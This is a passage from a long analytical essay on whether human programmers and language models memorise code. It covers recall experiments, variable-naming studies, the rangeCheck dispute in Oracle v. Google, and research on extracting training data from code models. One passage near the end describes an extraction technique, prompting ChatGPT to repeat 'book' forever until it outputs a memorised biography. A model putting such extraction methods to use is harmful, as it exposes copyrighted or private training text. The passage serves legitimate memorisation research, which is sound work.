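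For the second study, Pennington invited back 40 of the professionals and gave them 45 minutes to study a 200-line program that tracked the space for cables in industrial buildings. When they summarised the program, 57% of their statements were about its steps and 13% were about its purpose. After another half hour spent modifying the program, they did best on questions about purpose and the flow of data, and worse on the order of steps. Pennington suggests that programmers first form a picture of the program as a series of steps and later, if the work requires it, a second picture in terms of real things such as cables and buildings.

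This matters less for copyright than it might seem to, because section 102(b) leaves both procedures and purposes unprotected. A programmer may remember only the steps of `find`, or only that it locates an item, but anyone may reuse either. Still, people who argue that programmers and language models learn different things from code usually assume that reading code is enough to acquire its ideas, whereas the professionals in Pennington's study often had to work on a program before they could answer questions about its purpose.

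### When experts do worse than novices

Some experiments fit the premise better. In 1981 the psychologist Beth Adelson showed people the lines of three short routines in random order and asked them to recall the lines over several trials. Novices tended to group the lines by syntax, putting similar-looking statements together, while experts grouped them by the routine they came from. According to Pennington, the experts then grouped routines that followed similar procedures, not ones that served similar purposes.

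In a second study by Adelson, *When Novices Surpass Experts* (1984), experts were better than novices at working out what a program did. But they were worse at recognising programs they had analysed, according to *Expertise as mental set*, a paper on how knowledge of a subject can hinder problem solving. The same paper describes similar results in other fields. When asked to pick out the exact sentences from a text they had read, experts in its subject were more likely than novices to choose a synonymous sentence or an inference from the text. Expert radiologists were worse than novices at recognising normal X-rays they had seen before, but better at remembering unusual features.

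If memory for code works like memory for X-rays, an experienced programmer may forget the details of an ordinary binary search but remember an unusual trick in detail. A copied line would also be easiest to identify in such a trick.

Adelson's experts recognised programs less well than novices did, but Shneiderman's experts recalled more lines than novices. The instructions may partly explain the difference. Shneiderman asked people to memorise the text, and experts could use what they knew about programs to do it. People who are analysing a program have less reason to remember its wording once they know what it does, and programmers at work are usually trying to understand code, not memorise it. However, critics of studies like Adelson's object that the tasks suit the way novices work, in which case the results show only that experts do worse when they have to work like novices.

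### How much programmers rely on names and conventions

Programmers' memory of code depends partly on its form. Pennington describes a 1983 experiment in which programmers studied meaningful code, code with a normal structure but no meaning, and lines in random order. They recalled more of the meaningless but structured code than of the random lines, so the familiar structure must have helped. Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) likewise included both "grounding in the program text" and links between code and goals among five characteristics of programmers' mental pictures of code.

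Names are the part of code that readers most obviously use. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that they make up about a third of the tokens and two-thirds of the characters in large open-source projects. It also cites earlier research showing that developers who summarise code include nearly all the terms in its method names, and that misleading names do more harm than meaningless ones such as `a`, `b` and `c` because they can cause mistakes about what the code does. A reader could ignore a meaningless name and follow the logic, but many people evidently trust the names. Researchers look for the same shortcut in language models by renaming variables.

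Feitelson and colleagues also measured how often two developers would choose the same name. In their first experiment, 234 students and professionals read descriptions of programming tasks and named the variables and functions they would use. The researchers ignored differences in capitalisation and word separators, and corrected obvious misspellings. If pᵢ is the share of people who chose the i-th name, the chance that two people picked at random chose the same one is

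P(same name) = Σ pᵢ²

Across 47 naming questions, the median chance that two people chose the same name was 6.9%. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021), a follow-up designed to influence people's choice of words less, found a median of 4.9%. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) found 6.0%. Some questions produced far more agreement. In the 2021 follow-up, 17 of 40 people gave the same name to a variable holding an elevator's current position, and the chance of a match was 21%.

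These figures help to distinguish remembering code from reconstructing it. Suppose two programmers write the same algorithm separately and each names three variables. If each name had a 6.9% chance of matching, independently of the others, all three would match about once in 3,000 attempts. The real chance is usually higher, because someone who calls one variable `left` will probably call another `right`. It must be much higher still for a binary search, since so many textbooks and programs use `low`, `high` and `mid`. But a programmer who remembers only the idea of an unusual program will probably choose different names when writing it again, so a long run of matching names suggests that the programmer remembered the text or copied it.

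Feitelson and colleagues explain the variety of names with a model in which a programmer decides which concepts a name should include, picks a word for each concept, and then combines the words. Programmers who agree on what a variable means can therefore still choose different names for it. Most developers could understand a name someone else had chosen, though few would have chosen it themselves. In copyright terms, the concepts are close to ideas, and the words and their arrangement are closer to expression.

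The same experiment shows how easily people pick up wording. Most participants were Hebrew speakers fluent in English, and the researchers described some tasks in Hebrew because they worried that English descriptions would suggest particular words. One task involved the benefits that a customer earns by using a credit card. Practically everyone who read about it in English used the word "benefit" in the names they chose, although nobody had asked them to memorise it. People who read about it in Hebrew also used "treat", "gift" and "bonus". A programmer who reads `customerBenefits` in someone else's code and soon afterwards writes a similar program might well reuse the word, although the participants were reading descriptions of tasks, not code.

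### Reading code in a brain scanner

Brain imaging might show whether people process code as they process prose, and so whether results about prose are a good guide to how people read code. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned 24 people reading short Python programs and 19 reading programs in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children. Participants predicted what each program would do. They also solved equivalent problems written in ordinary sentences, so that the researchers could separate the effort of reading code from the effort of working out the answer.

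Code strongly activated the multiple demand system, a set of brain regions that people use for many kinds of difficult thinking, such as tasks that tax working memory. The same problems written as sentences activated it less. The brain's language system responded strongly to sentences but weakly to Python and hardly at all to ScratchJr. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* tested 15 programmers with at least five years' experience and similarly found that brain activity during code reading overlapped with activity during formal logic but not with the language network. The patterns of activity also differed between programs built around `for` loops and programs built around `if` statements, so they reflected something about the code's structure.

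Ivanova and colleagues gave half of their Python programs English variable names and the other half Japanese ones, which meant nothing to 18 of the 24 participants. The change made no difference to activity in the language system. The team suggests that participants paid little attention to what the names meant because they didn't need to know. This may not conflict with the evidence that programmers rely on names. A reader can predict the output of a few lines by following each step, but a maintainer who has to find the right part of a large program can't trace all of it and needs the names.

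Both teams scanned people while they read, and neither tested what they could remember afterwards. A reader could use the multiple demand system to work out a program and then forget the wording, the method or both. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about applying the 1967 experiment to code, because it tested people on language, and most of the brain's response to code was outside the language areas.

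### From minutes to years

The argument that programmers and language models learn different things from code concerns a programmer who reads some code and writes something similar months or years later, but the recall experiments tested people within minutes. Pennington's longest session lasted about two and a half hours, with the program on the screen for much of that time. In 1976 Shneiderman relayed a suggestion to test people again after a day or a week, without showing them the program, to see which parts they still remembered. More recent work has often still tested short-term recall. De Groot's 2022 Leiden University thesis, for example, again used normal and scrambled code, this time in Java.

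Judging by the research on prose, a programmer who reads an unfamiliar function once will probably forget most of its wording well within a year. It is less clear how much programmers remember of code they have read many times, written themselves or maintained for years. Claude Arney, who had worked on ADAPTER before he wrote OSCAR for Altai, might have remembered much of ADAPTER without the stolen files. Experts in McKeithen's study gained more from each further reading than beginners did, but the study covered only five readings in one sitting.

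Recall tests also miss some of what people retain, because they measure only what people can produce when they try to remember. The English readers in Feitelson's experiment weren't trying to remember anything when they wrote "benefit". A programmer may likewise reuse a name or a few lines without realising where they came from.

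## How often do programmers reproduce other people's code?

Two programs can share a passage because a programmer copied it deliberately, because a programmer remembered it and mistook it for a new idea, or because two people wrote it independently. Both kinds of copying are evidence against the view that programmers take only ideas from the code they read, but writing the same code independently is not, even though the matching passages may look exactly the same.

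### Copying without realising it

Psychologists call unconscious copying cryptomnesia. In 1989 Alan Brown of Southern Methodist University and his student Dana Murphy published three experiments on it. Students in a group took turns naming members of a category, such as sports. Later they tried to recall their own answers and to add ones that nobody in the group had given. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants mistook other people's ideas for their own in 3 to 9% of cases. An account quoted by The Marginalian (2014) adds that they did so more often when writing than when speaking. The students had heard the original answers, though, whereas programmers mostly read code before writing it. The account doesn't show whether people who had read the answers would behave the same way.

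The rate depends heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" finding words in puzzles, then tried to recall their own words and find new ones. They plagiarised much more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The rate also varied with the delay before the test and with how thoroughly people had processed the words.

A review of two decades of this research, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), favours an explanation based on source monitoring, which is keeping track of where a memory came from. A person can remember an idea but forget who had it. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a 2007 experiment in which people who had improved someone else's idea were more likely to claim it later as their own, even when they were asked directly about its source. Imagining the idea had no such effect. Programmers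 spend much of their time fixing and extending other people's code, so they may be especially prone to this mistake.

However, these experiments tested single words and short ideas, not code. Unwittingly repeating "tennis" requires much less memory for wording than unwittingly repeating ten lines of a program.

The best-known legal example also comes from outside programming. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, Judge Owen (1976) had to decide whether George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", which the Chiffons recorded in 1962. Harrison knew the earlier song, which had been number one in the United States for five weeks. Both songs repeat one short phrase four times and then move to a second phrase, which is heard three times in Harrison's song and four in the original. They have identical harmonies and the same grace note at the same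 point. Neither phrase was new, but Harrison's own expert witness had never come across the two in that sequence.

Owen concluded that Harrison had not copied deliberately, but knew subconsciously that the combination had already worked in a song he did not consciously remember. Subconscious copying was still infringement. A programmer who unwittingly reproduces protected code can't use having forgotten the source as a defense either.

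Owen could not test Harrison's memory. He inferred unconscious copying from Harrison's knowledge of the song and from how unusual the match was. In a commentary on the case, Cronin compares the shared grace note to a copied mistake, which is hard to explain as coincidence. But music may be a poor guide to code. People often remember a melody note for note, as Brauneis observed, and they read few functions as often as they hear a hit song.

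### Nine lines in Android

The lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court as *Google v. Oracle* included a small dispute over one programmer's code. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2012), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Joshua Bloch worked from 1996 to 2004 at Sun, which developed the Java programming language, and wrote a nine-line function there called `rangeCheck`. A program can use it before sorting part of a list to check that the requested start and end positions are valid.

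Bloch then moved to Google. Around 2007 he wrote a faster sorting program, Timsort, in his spare time, and included the same `rangeCheck`. He meant to give Timsort to Sun's open version of Java, and Sun accepted it. In 2009, while working on Google's Android phone software, he added Timsort to Android as well. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google that year.

Bloch testified that he had copied the function "as a temporary measure", according to courtroom notes in *Judge Alsup Decides He, Not the Jury, Will Decide the Issue*, published by pj (2012) on the legal news site Groklaw. He expected Sun to merge Timsort into the file that already contained `rangeCheck`, which would remove the duplicate. But AppleInsider's *Google engineers defend source code, email in Oracle lawsuit over Java* reports that when Oracle asked whether he had copied the nine lines, he answered "I don't recall". In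 a deposition the year before, he had said that he probably did, because the name and the order of the code were the same. Bloch most likely reused the code deliberately, but he partly inferred this from the match.

Google conceded the copying but argued that it was too trivial to count as infringement. The jury found infringement, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit left that finding in place in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2014). According to OSNews, Judge Alsup, who also writes programs, told Oracle's lawyer, "I've written blocks of code like rangeCheck a hundred times before."

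Oracle checked all 15 million lines of Android and, apart from the declarations that name and specify Java's functions, the only copied code it found was `rangeCheck` and eight test files that never reached a phone. This is weak evidence that programmers seldom copy, because Google had set out to write its own versions of Java's functions and Oracle was looking only for its own code. A search for code from any source might have found more.

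### Copying from Stack Overflow

Programmers copy much more freely when nobody has told them not to. On the website Stack Overflow, they answer each other's questions, often with short pieces of code. The site's copyleft licence lets anyone reuse these snippets but requires them to credit the source. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, asked developers about their habits and then searched public code for copied snippets.

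In one survey of 122 developers, 79% had copied or adapted a snippet within the past month, and 39% within the past week. When asked about the most recent time, 49% said they had given no reference, and 40% said they had added a comment with a link. Only about 12% of the developers contacted replied, and those who did may not be typical.

The searches don't depend on what developers admit. Baltes and Diehl looked for Java snippets in three ways:

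- They searched every Java file in a large GitHub data set for the ten snippets that developers credited most often.
- They ran a clone detector on 227 popular snippets and 2,313 popular projects.
- They looked for exact matches between 29,370 snippets and about 1.7 million files.

They estimated that developers credit at most a quarter of the snippets they copy. At most 1.8% of the repositories containing code from the site used it in a way compatible with the licence. In a second survey, about two-thirds of developers did not know what the licence was or what it required.

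The searches focused on Type-1 clones, so they would have missed many copied snippets with renamed variables. The true amount of copying is probably higher.

This is strong evidence that programmers copy other people's code, but it doesn't show what they learn from it. A developer can paste a function without reading it carefully and remember neither its method nor its text. The evidence does weaken the claim that human programmers take only lessons from public code while models take the code itself. Many programmers take both, and they often break the licence when they copy the code.

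### How often programmers write the same thing

Researchers need to compare a great deal of software to know how much code to expect to match without copying. Gabel and Su began *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (2010) by asking how much of a new project a programmer with a broken keyboard could complete by pasting only fragments of existing code.

Gabel and Su measured how much code is repeated across about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, which together contain about 420 million lines. They divided each program into tokens as a compiler would, so that a name such as `fromIndex` is a single token. For every run of a given number of tokens in a project, they looked for the same run elsewhere in the collection. A token counted as redundant if at least one run containing it had a match. They ignored duplicate files, files with the same name and the standard lines that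 load other code, because matches there would be weak evidence of how people write.

These are the median percentages of redundant tokens in the Java projects:

| Length of run | Identical text | Names may differ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 69.5% | 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 9.6% | 72.2% |
| 35 tokens | 3.9% | 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 120 tokens | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Six tokens is about one line, so almost every line of a typical project also exists somewhere else, at least after consistent renaming. Gabel and Su found that passages of code up to about seven lines long were generally not unique. Results for C were similar, and C++ had somewhat less repetition.

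The gap between the columns is widest at around 20 tokens, or three lines. At that length, programmers often write the same structure but choose different names, as we would expect from the naming experiments by Feitelson and colleagues. At 77 tokens and beyond, allowing for different names matters much less. Gabel and Su think that most of these long matches are deliberate copies. They can't be sure about any particular match, because people sometimes rename what they copy and sometimes write identical code by chance.

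Code is also easier to predict than English. Hindle, Barr and colleagues measured this in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012) with n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in other text. They reported cross-entropy, which is the average next-token loss in bits. A score of 2 bits is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens, and 8 bits to choosing among 256. The score for English fell from about 10 bits with no context to just under 8 with the longest context, while the score for Java fell below 2 bits in some cases.

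Java's small vocabulary of keywords and strict grammar do not seem to explain the whole difference in predictability. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. A project was always easier to predict from its own code than from another project's. Grammar alone should have helped equally in both cases, so each project evidently had its own names and coding habits.

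This also limits what we can infer about coincidence from the low scores. They came from a model trained on 90% of a project and tested on the rest, so they partly reflect programmers repeating themselves and their colleagues. Programs written separately by two strangers would have less in common.

### What a short match proves

Suppose someone finds a few lines of their code in another program and alleges copying. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the match on the odds:

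odds of copying after the match = odds before × P(match if copied) ÷ P(match if written independently)

The Java figures give a rough estimate of the last term when the accuser has searched a very large collection. If a copied passage always matches, finding one identical line multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.695). Finding an identical run of 35 tokens multiplies them by about 26, or by only about 4 if the accuser ignores differences in names. These are underestimates, because some of Gabel and Su's matches were themselves copies.

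A loose standard for matching can make a match almost useless as evidence of copying. When Gabel and Su ignored names and let up to four tokens differ, more than half of the code in a typical Java project had a 35-token match elsewhere. Searching more code also produces more matches. When they tested one game against growing samples of their collection, the share of its code with a match kept rising, though more slowly towards the end. A match is therefore stronger evidence if the accuser compared two particular programs than if they found it by searching millions of files.

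`rangeCheck`, whose text appears in ITPUB's *Why Oracle's 9‑Line Java Code Became the Most Controversial and Valuable Snippet*, has 63 tokens. Judge Alsup, who had written similar functions himself, was right that any competent programmer could write one to do the same checks. But few would independently produce the same 63 tokens, including the names and the error messages.

A longer match isn't always stronger evidence of copying. The binary search function `find` has 66 tokens, slightly more than `rangeCheck`, but an identical copy of it would be weaker evidence of copying from any particular program, because two programmers could both have taken its familiar wording from textbooks. An odd name, a needless step or a shared bug would be better evidence, for the same reason that Harrison's grace note was.

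Baltes and Diehl quote a rule of thumb from Arnoud Engelfriet, a Dutch specialist in technology law, that code isn't creative enough for copyright if two programmers would write substantially the same thing. The short matches that arise most easily by chance are therefore the least likely to contain anything protected, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

In *Oracle v. Google*, Judge Alsup asked the lawyers what would happen if an overlap were accidental. According to pj, Oracle's side answered that proving copying requires showing access to the original as well as substantial similarity. The access requirement helps distinguish copying from coincidence when a programmer has seen only some of the relevant code, but it helps little when a model was trained on most public code. An accuser then has to rely on the length and rarity of the match, or on a comparison with a model that wasn't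 trained on the file.

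## How much of their training code can models repeat?

To test whether a model has memorized a file, researchers usually give it the start of the file and compare its continuation with the real text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common version, which uses 100-token passages from the training data. The model receives the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and has to produce the other 50, called the suffix. Most earlier studies counted only exact copies of the suffix.

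The result depends on how the software picks each token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one. Software for everyday use often draws tokens at random instead, in proportion to their probabilities. The chance of getting the whole suffix is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding will reproduce the passage every time, but random sampling will do so only about once in 194 attempts, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. At 0.99 per token, sampling succeeds about 60% of the time. Some researchers therefore measure the probability of reproducing a passage instead of recording a single success or failure, as in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026).

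Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. A model that continued the binary search function `find` perfectly, except that it wrote `centre` for `mid`, would fail the test. Near-verbatim tests allow such differences, but researchers have to decide how many to allow.

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) distinguishes extraction from regurgitation. In extraction, a user deliberately gets a model to produce a near-exact copy of training data. In regurgitation, the model produces such a copy whatever the user intended. Extraction tests show what a determined person can get out of a model, but not how often a programmer who is just trying to finish a job will receive somebody else's code.

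### Correct continuations that aren't memories

`find` would be a poor choice for an extraction test, because a model trained on thousands of binary searches could complete it correctly without having memorized this particular copy, or even having been trained on it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that models can sometimes complete a text word for word even when that exact text wasn't in their training data.

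*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) illustrates the problem with an absurd test in which the prompt contains a training text and tells the model to repeat it. Capable models nearly always succeed, but they do just as well with texts they were not trained on. The paper proposes also running every test on comparable texts from outside the training data, and counting a passage as extracted only if the model gives it a higher probability than general predictability would explain.

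Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, set a separate standard for each text. They train a model without the text and note the lowest loss it ever reaches on it. They say that a second model, trained with the text, has memorized it only if its loss falls below that level:

memorization score = (best loss without the text − loss with it) ÷ best loss without the text

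If the model's best loss on a text is 0.5 without training on it, and training on it lowers the loss to 0.1, the score is 0.8. But if the model could reach 0.1 without that training, the score is zero, however well it recites the text.

The team tried this on artificial languages with known grammars. A simple recall test suggested that models memorized the most frequent strings first. The new score reversed the order, because frequent strings had more in common with the rest of the language and models could learn to predict them from other examples. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that recall tests greatly exaggerate memorization. They also found that models had to memorize some strings to learn a language as well as possible. Real code is much messier than these languages, but the same correction should matter most for stock code such as `find`.

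### Copilot in 2021

The fast inverse square root from *Quake III* is the opposite of stock code. It treats the bits of a number as an integer, halves that integer, subtracts the result from an unexplained constant, and then refines this rough answer. According to Wired's *GitHub’s Commercial AI Tool Was Built From Open Source Code* (2021), the game's programmers knew it was a hack, and one of them swore about it in a comment. Copilot produced the same lines for Armin Ronacher in July 2021. Two people would not write those lines independently, so Copilot must have memorized them.

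Ronacher's prompt gave Copilot a good deal of help because, as DeVault explained, it included the function's popular name and the opening characters of its definition, `float Q_`. This makes it a case of extraction. Copilot also added a notice crediting a V. Petkov, who had not written the code. The model reproduced the function without its link to its authors, much as people in the cryptomnesia experiments remembered an idea but forgot whose it was.

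A study of ordinary use appeared the same summer. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, GitHub (2021) examined the Python suggestions that Copilot had made to employees during its internal trial. The data covered 396 "user weeks", meaning weeks in which one person used Copilot for Python. A filter picked out suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Punctuation marks counted as words and spacing was ignored, so 60 words is about six lines. An employee then sorted the matches by hand:

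| Stage | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 |
| At least 60 words in common with training code | 473 |
| After removing near-repeats of other matches | 185 |
| After removing repetitive sequences, standard lists and stock solutions | 41 |

The 473 matches are about 0.1% of all suggestions, the same figure the Rothchilds relied on. The 41 that remained, which GitHub calls recitations, are about one in 11,000 suggestions. A programmer would have seen one roughly every ten weeks.

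Much of the reduction depends on judgment. `find` is long enough to pass the filter, but GitHub would probably have excluded it as a stock solution. Excluding stock solutions is reasonable if the aim is to find copying from particular authors, though someone who objects to any long match would prefer the figure of 185. GitHub published the matching passages so others could sort them differently.

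All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten files of public code, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. One was the text of the GPL, which Copilot had processed more than 700,000 times. Copilot mostly recited at the start of a file, when it had little context.

GitHub was assessing its own product, and its figures leave out copies with renamed variables, as the Rothchilds warned. Still, the low rate is believable for unprompted, word-for-word copying by that model. It looks low beside Gabel and Su's finding that 1.8% of the tokens in a typical Java project belong to runs of 77 tokens that also occur elsewhere, but this doesn't show that Copilot copied less than people do. Gabel and Su's figure covers finished projects, while GitHub's covers individual suggestions, many of them too short to contain a long match.

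### Newer models and harder tests

Newer models can repeat code that is more specialised than licences and coursework. SWE-Bench Verified was a widely used test in which models had to fix real bugs in open-source projects. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the test in 2026 after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes exactly or almost exactly. A fix for one bug is much less common than the GPL, although people may have posted many copies of these fixes online because the test was popular.

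*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares extraction with more ordinary prompting. In its extraction test, a model called Comma received the starts of about 1,000 training documents, ten times each, and reproduced the next 50 tokens in 2.15% of attempts. All of these successes came from 3.1% of the documents, for which the model succeeded in about seven attempts out of ten.

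Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, tested six models with between 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights. To get code that the models had not already processed, they collected 1,346 files from Python projects created after the newest model's release. They then fine-tuned the models (continued training the finished models on a small collection) with six passes through most of this code.

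Catal and colleagues tested 3,000 passages of 100 tokens and sampled five continuations for each. They discounted any passage that a model could already complete before fine-tuning. A continuation counted as near-verbatim if it scored above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that averages two comparisons of tokens, one of grammatical structure and one of how values pass between variables. A copy with a few names changed can therefore still count.

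The models repeated licence texts far more often than anything else. Within the code, they most often repeated import statements, the lines that load other code. They also repeated some loops and `if` statements, but mostly with small changes, so exact matching would have missed many of them. They were most likely to repeat passages that were frequent or that were simple and compressible. Licences and import statements are a small part of what programmers object to having copied, since a programmer seldom writes the licence and has little choice about how to write an import. But the models also repeated some passages that were unique to one project.

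The same researchers tried to prevent memorization with differential privacy. In ordinary gradient descent, an unusual passage can change the model's weights a lot. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change them at each step, then adds random noise, so the finished model would be much the same without that example. Even the weakest of three privacy settings cut the repetition of licences by about 70% and nearly eliminated repeated imports, but it cut the repetition of control-flow code (loops and `if` statements) by only about 20%.

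The private models were slightly worse at predicting the next token, but they did about as well as the others on 164 standard programming problems and on 45 problems taken from the fine-tuning files. So the models apparently did not need to remember the text of those files to solve problems based on them.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the models could already program before fine-tuning, so most of their ability was never at risk. Also, with six models, the statistical test could detect a difference only if all six changed in the same direction. Catal and colleagues did not test whether a developer could train a capable coding model this way from scratch.

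*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of memorization without knowing exactly what was in the training data. It defines a model's memorization advantage as the gap between its performance on material from its training data and on similar new material. To estimate this gap, the researchers changed the wording of test questions in five increasingly severe steps, paraphrasing descriptions or renaming variables. The score is the largest drop in performance between one step and the next, on the theory that a model relying on memory will fail abruptly when familiar wording changes.

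One study tested eight open coding models on 19 sets of problems. Most scored below 0.4 on writing code from descriptions, but StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems in its training data. This looks like memorization, though StarCoder scored much lower on CodeContests, which was also in its training data. All the models scored between 0.4 and 0.7 when writing tests for programs, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security repairs that researchers have long suspected of leaking into training data.

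Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models learned general lessons from the security repairs. They acknowledge that a model exposed to many copies of a text may instead learn to tolerate small changes around it. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model that understands a problem poorly may also fail when the wording changes. The scores measure how fragile a model's performance is, so a programmer can't use them to work out how much of their code it could repeat.

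### What makes a passage stick

Each time a passage appears in training, gradient descent makes its tokens a little more probable. Copies in different files therefore have much the same effect as repeated passes through one file. Copilot processed each file only once, so a snippet had to appear in many files before the model could repeat it, as GitHub explained. In the experiment by Catal and colleagues, the set of passages one model could repeat changed from one pass to the next, but became more stable as training went on.

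Larger models memorize more, and duplicated text is more likely to be memorized. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) cites evidence for both effects and adds that longer prompts bring out more memorized text. A longer prompt can identify a passage that a shorter one leaves ambiguous, so a study that uses short prefixes will miss some of what a model has memorized.

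### Why a model can't store everything

Even a large model has far too little room for all its training code. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much room there is by treating memory as compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits someone needs to encode it with the model's help. A text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. To exclude general skill, the team subtracts what a reference model can already predict:

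memorized bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

Suppose the reference model needs 100 bits to encode an unusual function, and adding the trained model reduces this to 20. The trained model then holds 80 bits of information specific to that function.

To measure total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode the strings had to come from memorization. As they added more strings, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

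OpenCoder, one of the models in the memorization-advantage study, makes a convenient example because its developers disclosed its training data. It has 8 billion weights, and its main corpus contains 960 billion tokens:

capacity = 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

average share = 28.8 billion bits ÷ 960 billion tokens = 0.03 bits per token

At that rate, the 66 tokens of `find` get about two bits, enough to record a choice among four possibilities. Storing all 66 tokens would take much more. Even if OpenCoder's general knowledge of code were so good that it needed only one extra bit to identify each token, its entire capacity would cover about 29 billion tokens, or 3% of the corpus.

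The 3.6-bit figure is only a rough guide, since Morris's models were much smaller than OpenCoder. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with a different set-up and found about 0.8 bits per weight, which would reduce the 3% to less than 1%. On either estimate, OpenCoder can't store most of its training code word for word.

This doesn't rule out a model repeating any particular file. If a file averages 1,000 tokens, 29 billion tokens is still 29 million files. A model also doesn't divide its capacity equally, and may use a great deal of it on a famous function and almost none on an obscure one.

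Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to store less about individual samples and to learn patterns it could reuse. This is evidence against the idea that a model is just a compressed archive of its training data. But reusable patterns can be naming habits as well as algorithms, so a model that generalises may not be learning only ideas.

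### Is the text in the model or in the prompt?

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had repeated, OpenAI suggested that the newspaper had either told the model to repeat them or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes copyright too, because someone who measures its length precisely enough and converts the number into text in the right way can find any article they like.

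Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the instructions for reading the toothpick have to contain the whole article, so the toothpick contributes nothing. They make the same point with an imaginary model that outputs its prompt. It can produce any text because the text is already in the prompt, so it has memorized none. A real language model will continue some texts accurately and not others, and the continuation isn't in the prompt. They conclude that the information must be in the weights, where training put it.

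In Cooper and Grimmelmann's most striking example, the prompt contained none of the original text. Researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever, and after a while it stopped and produced a nearly exact copy of a biography of the novelist Holly Black. Cooper and Grimmelmann think it doesn't matter that nobody can read the biography by looking at the model's weights, since nobody can hear a song by looking at the numbers in an MP3 file either.

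*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) provides further evidence that a model can contain text it does not normally output. After researchers fine-tuned three companies' models to expand plot summaries, the models reproduced long passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the best reply in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026). They accept that a model holds information about its training data but deny that extraction proves it holds a copy. A PDF reader can open a file without any prior information about its contents, whereas someone who extracts text from a model often starts with part of that text, knows what to look for, and uses an unreliable procedure. Haviv and colleagues compare this to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive with specialist tools and prior knowledge. They add that researchers have reconstructed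 images from people's brain activity, yet nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

The reply is strongest when the prompt is long or the text is predictable. Morris and colleagues likewise point out that a suitably contrived prompt can make a model output almost any string. The reply is weaker against the "book" example, where the prompt supplied none of the biography. The researchers needed a nine-terabyte collection of web text to confirm that such outputs came from training data, but they did not use it to produce them.

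Cooper and Grimmelmann concede that a model, unlike a folder of image files, has no standard way to find and open each item. They also take no position on whether any model infringes. So the two sides agree that the weights can hold information about particular texts, and they disagree mainly about what counts as a copy, which is a question for courts.

Researchers can measure how much of a given text comes from a model's weights. Suppose that, given the same prompt, a model never trained on a passage would continue it correctly with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, and a model trained on it would do so with probability 2⁻⁵. Training on that passage then supplied about 55 bits of information that neither the prompt nor general skill could provide. The figure would probably be high for *Quake III*'s strange constant. It would be close to zero for `find`, because almost any coding model could finish it.

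## Can a model keep a program's logic without its text?

Extraction tests compare text, so they can miss cases where a model has kept a program's logic but writes it differently. This matters most for programs whose rules nobody could guess.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues, mostly at Meta, looked for models that had kept a program's logic without its text. They define functional memorization as a model reproducing the behaviour of a particular training program in different code, when a model that had not seen the program does not.

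### Comparing models with and without the code

The last part of that definition is a counterfactual comparison, like the one Ghosh and colleagues made between models trained with and without a text. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave an earlier version for systems that assign labels to examples, such as species names to photographs of birds:

memorization of an example = P(correct label after training on all examples) − P(correct label after training on all the others)

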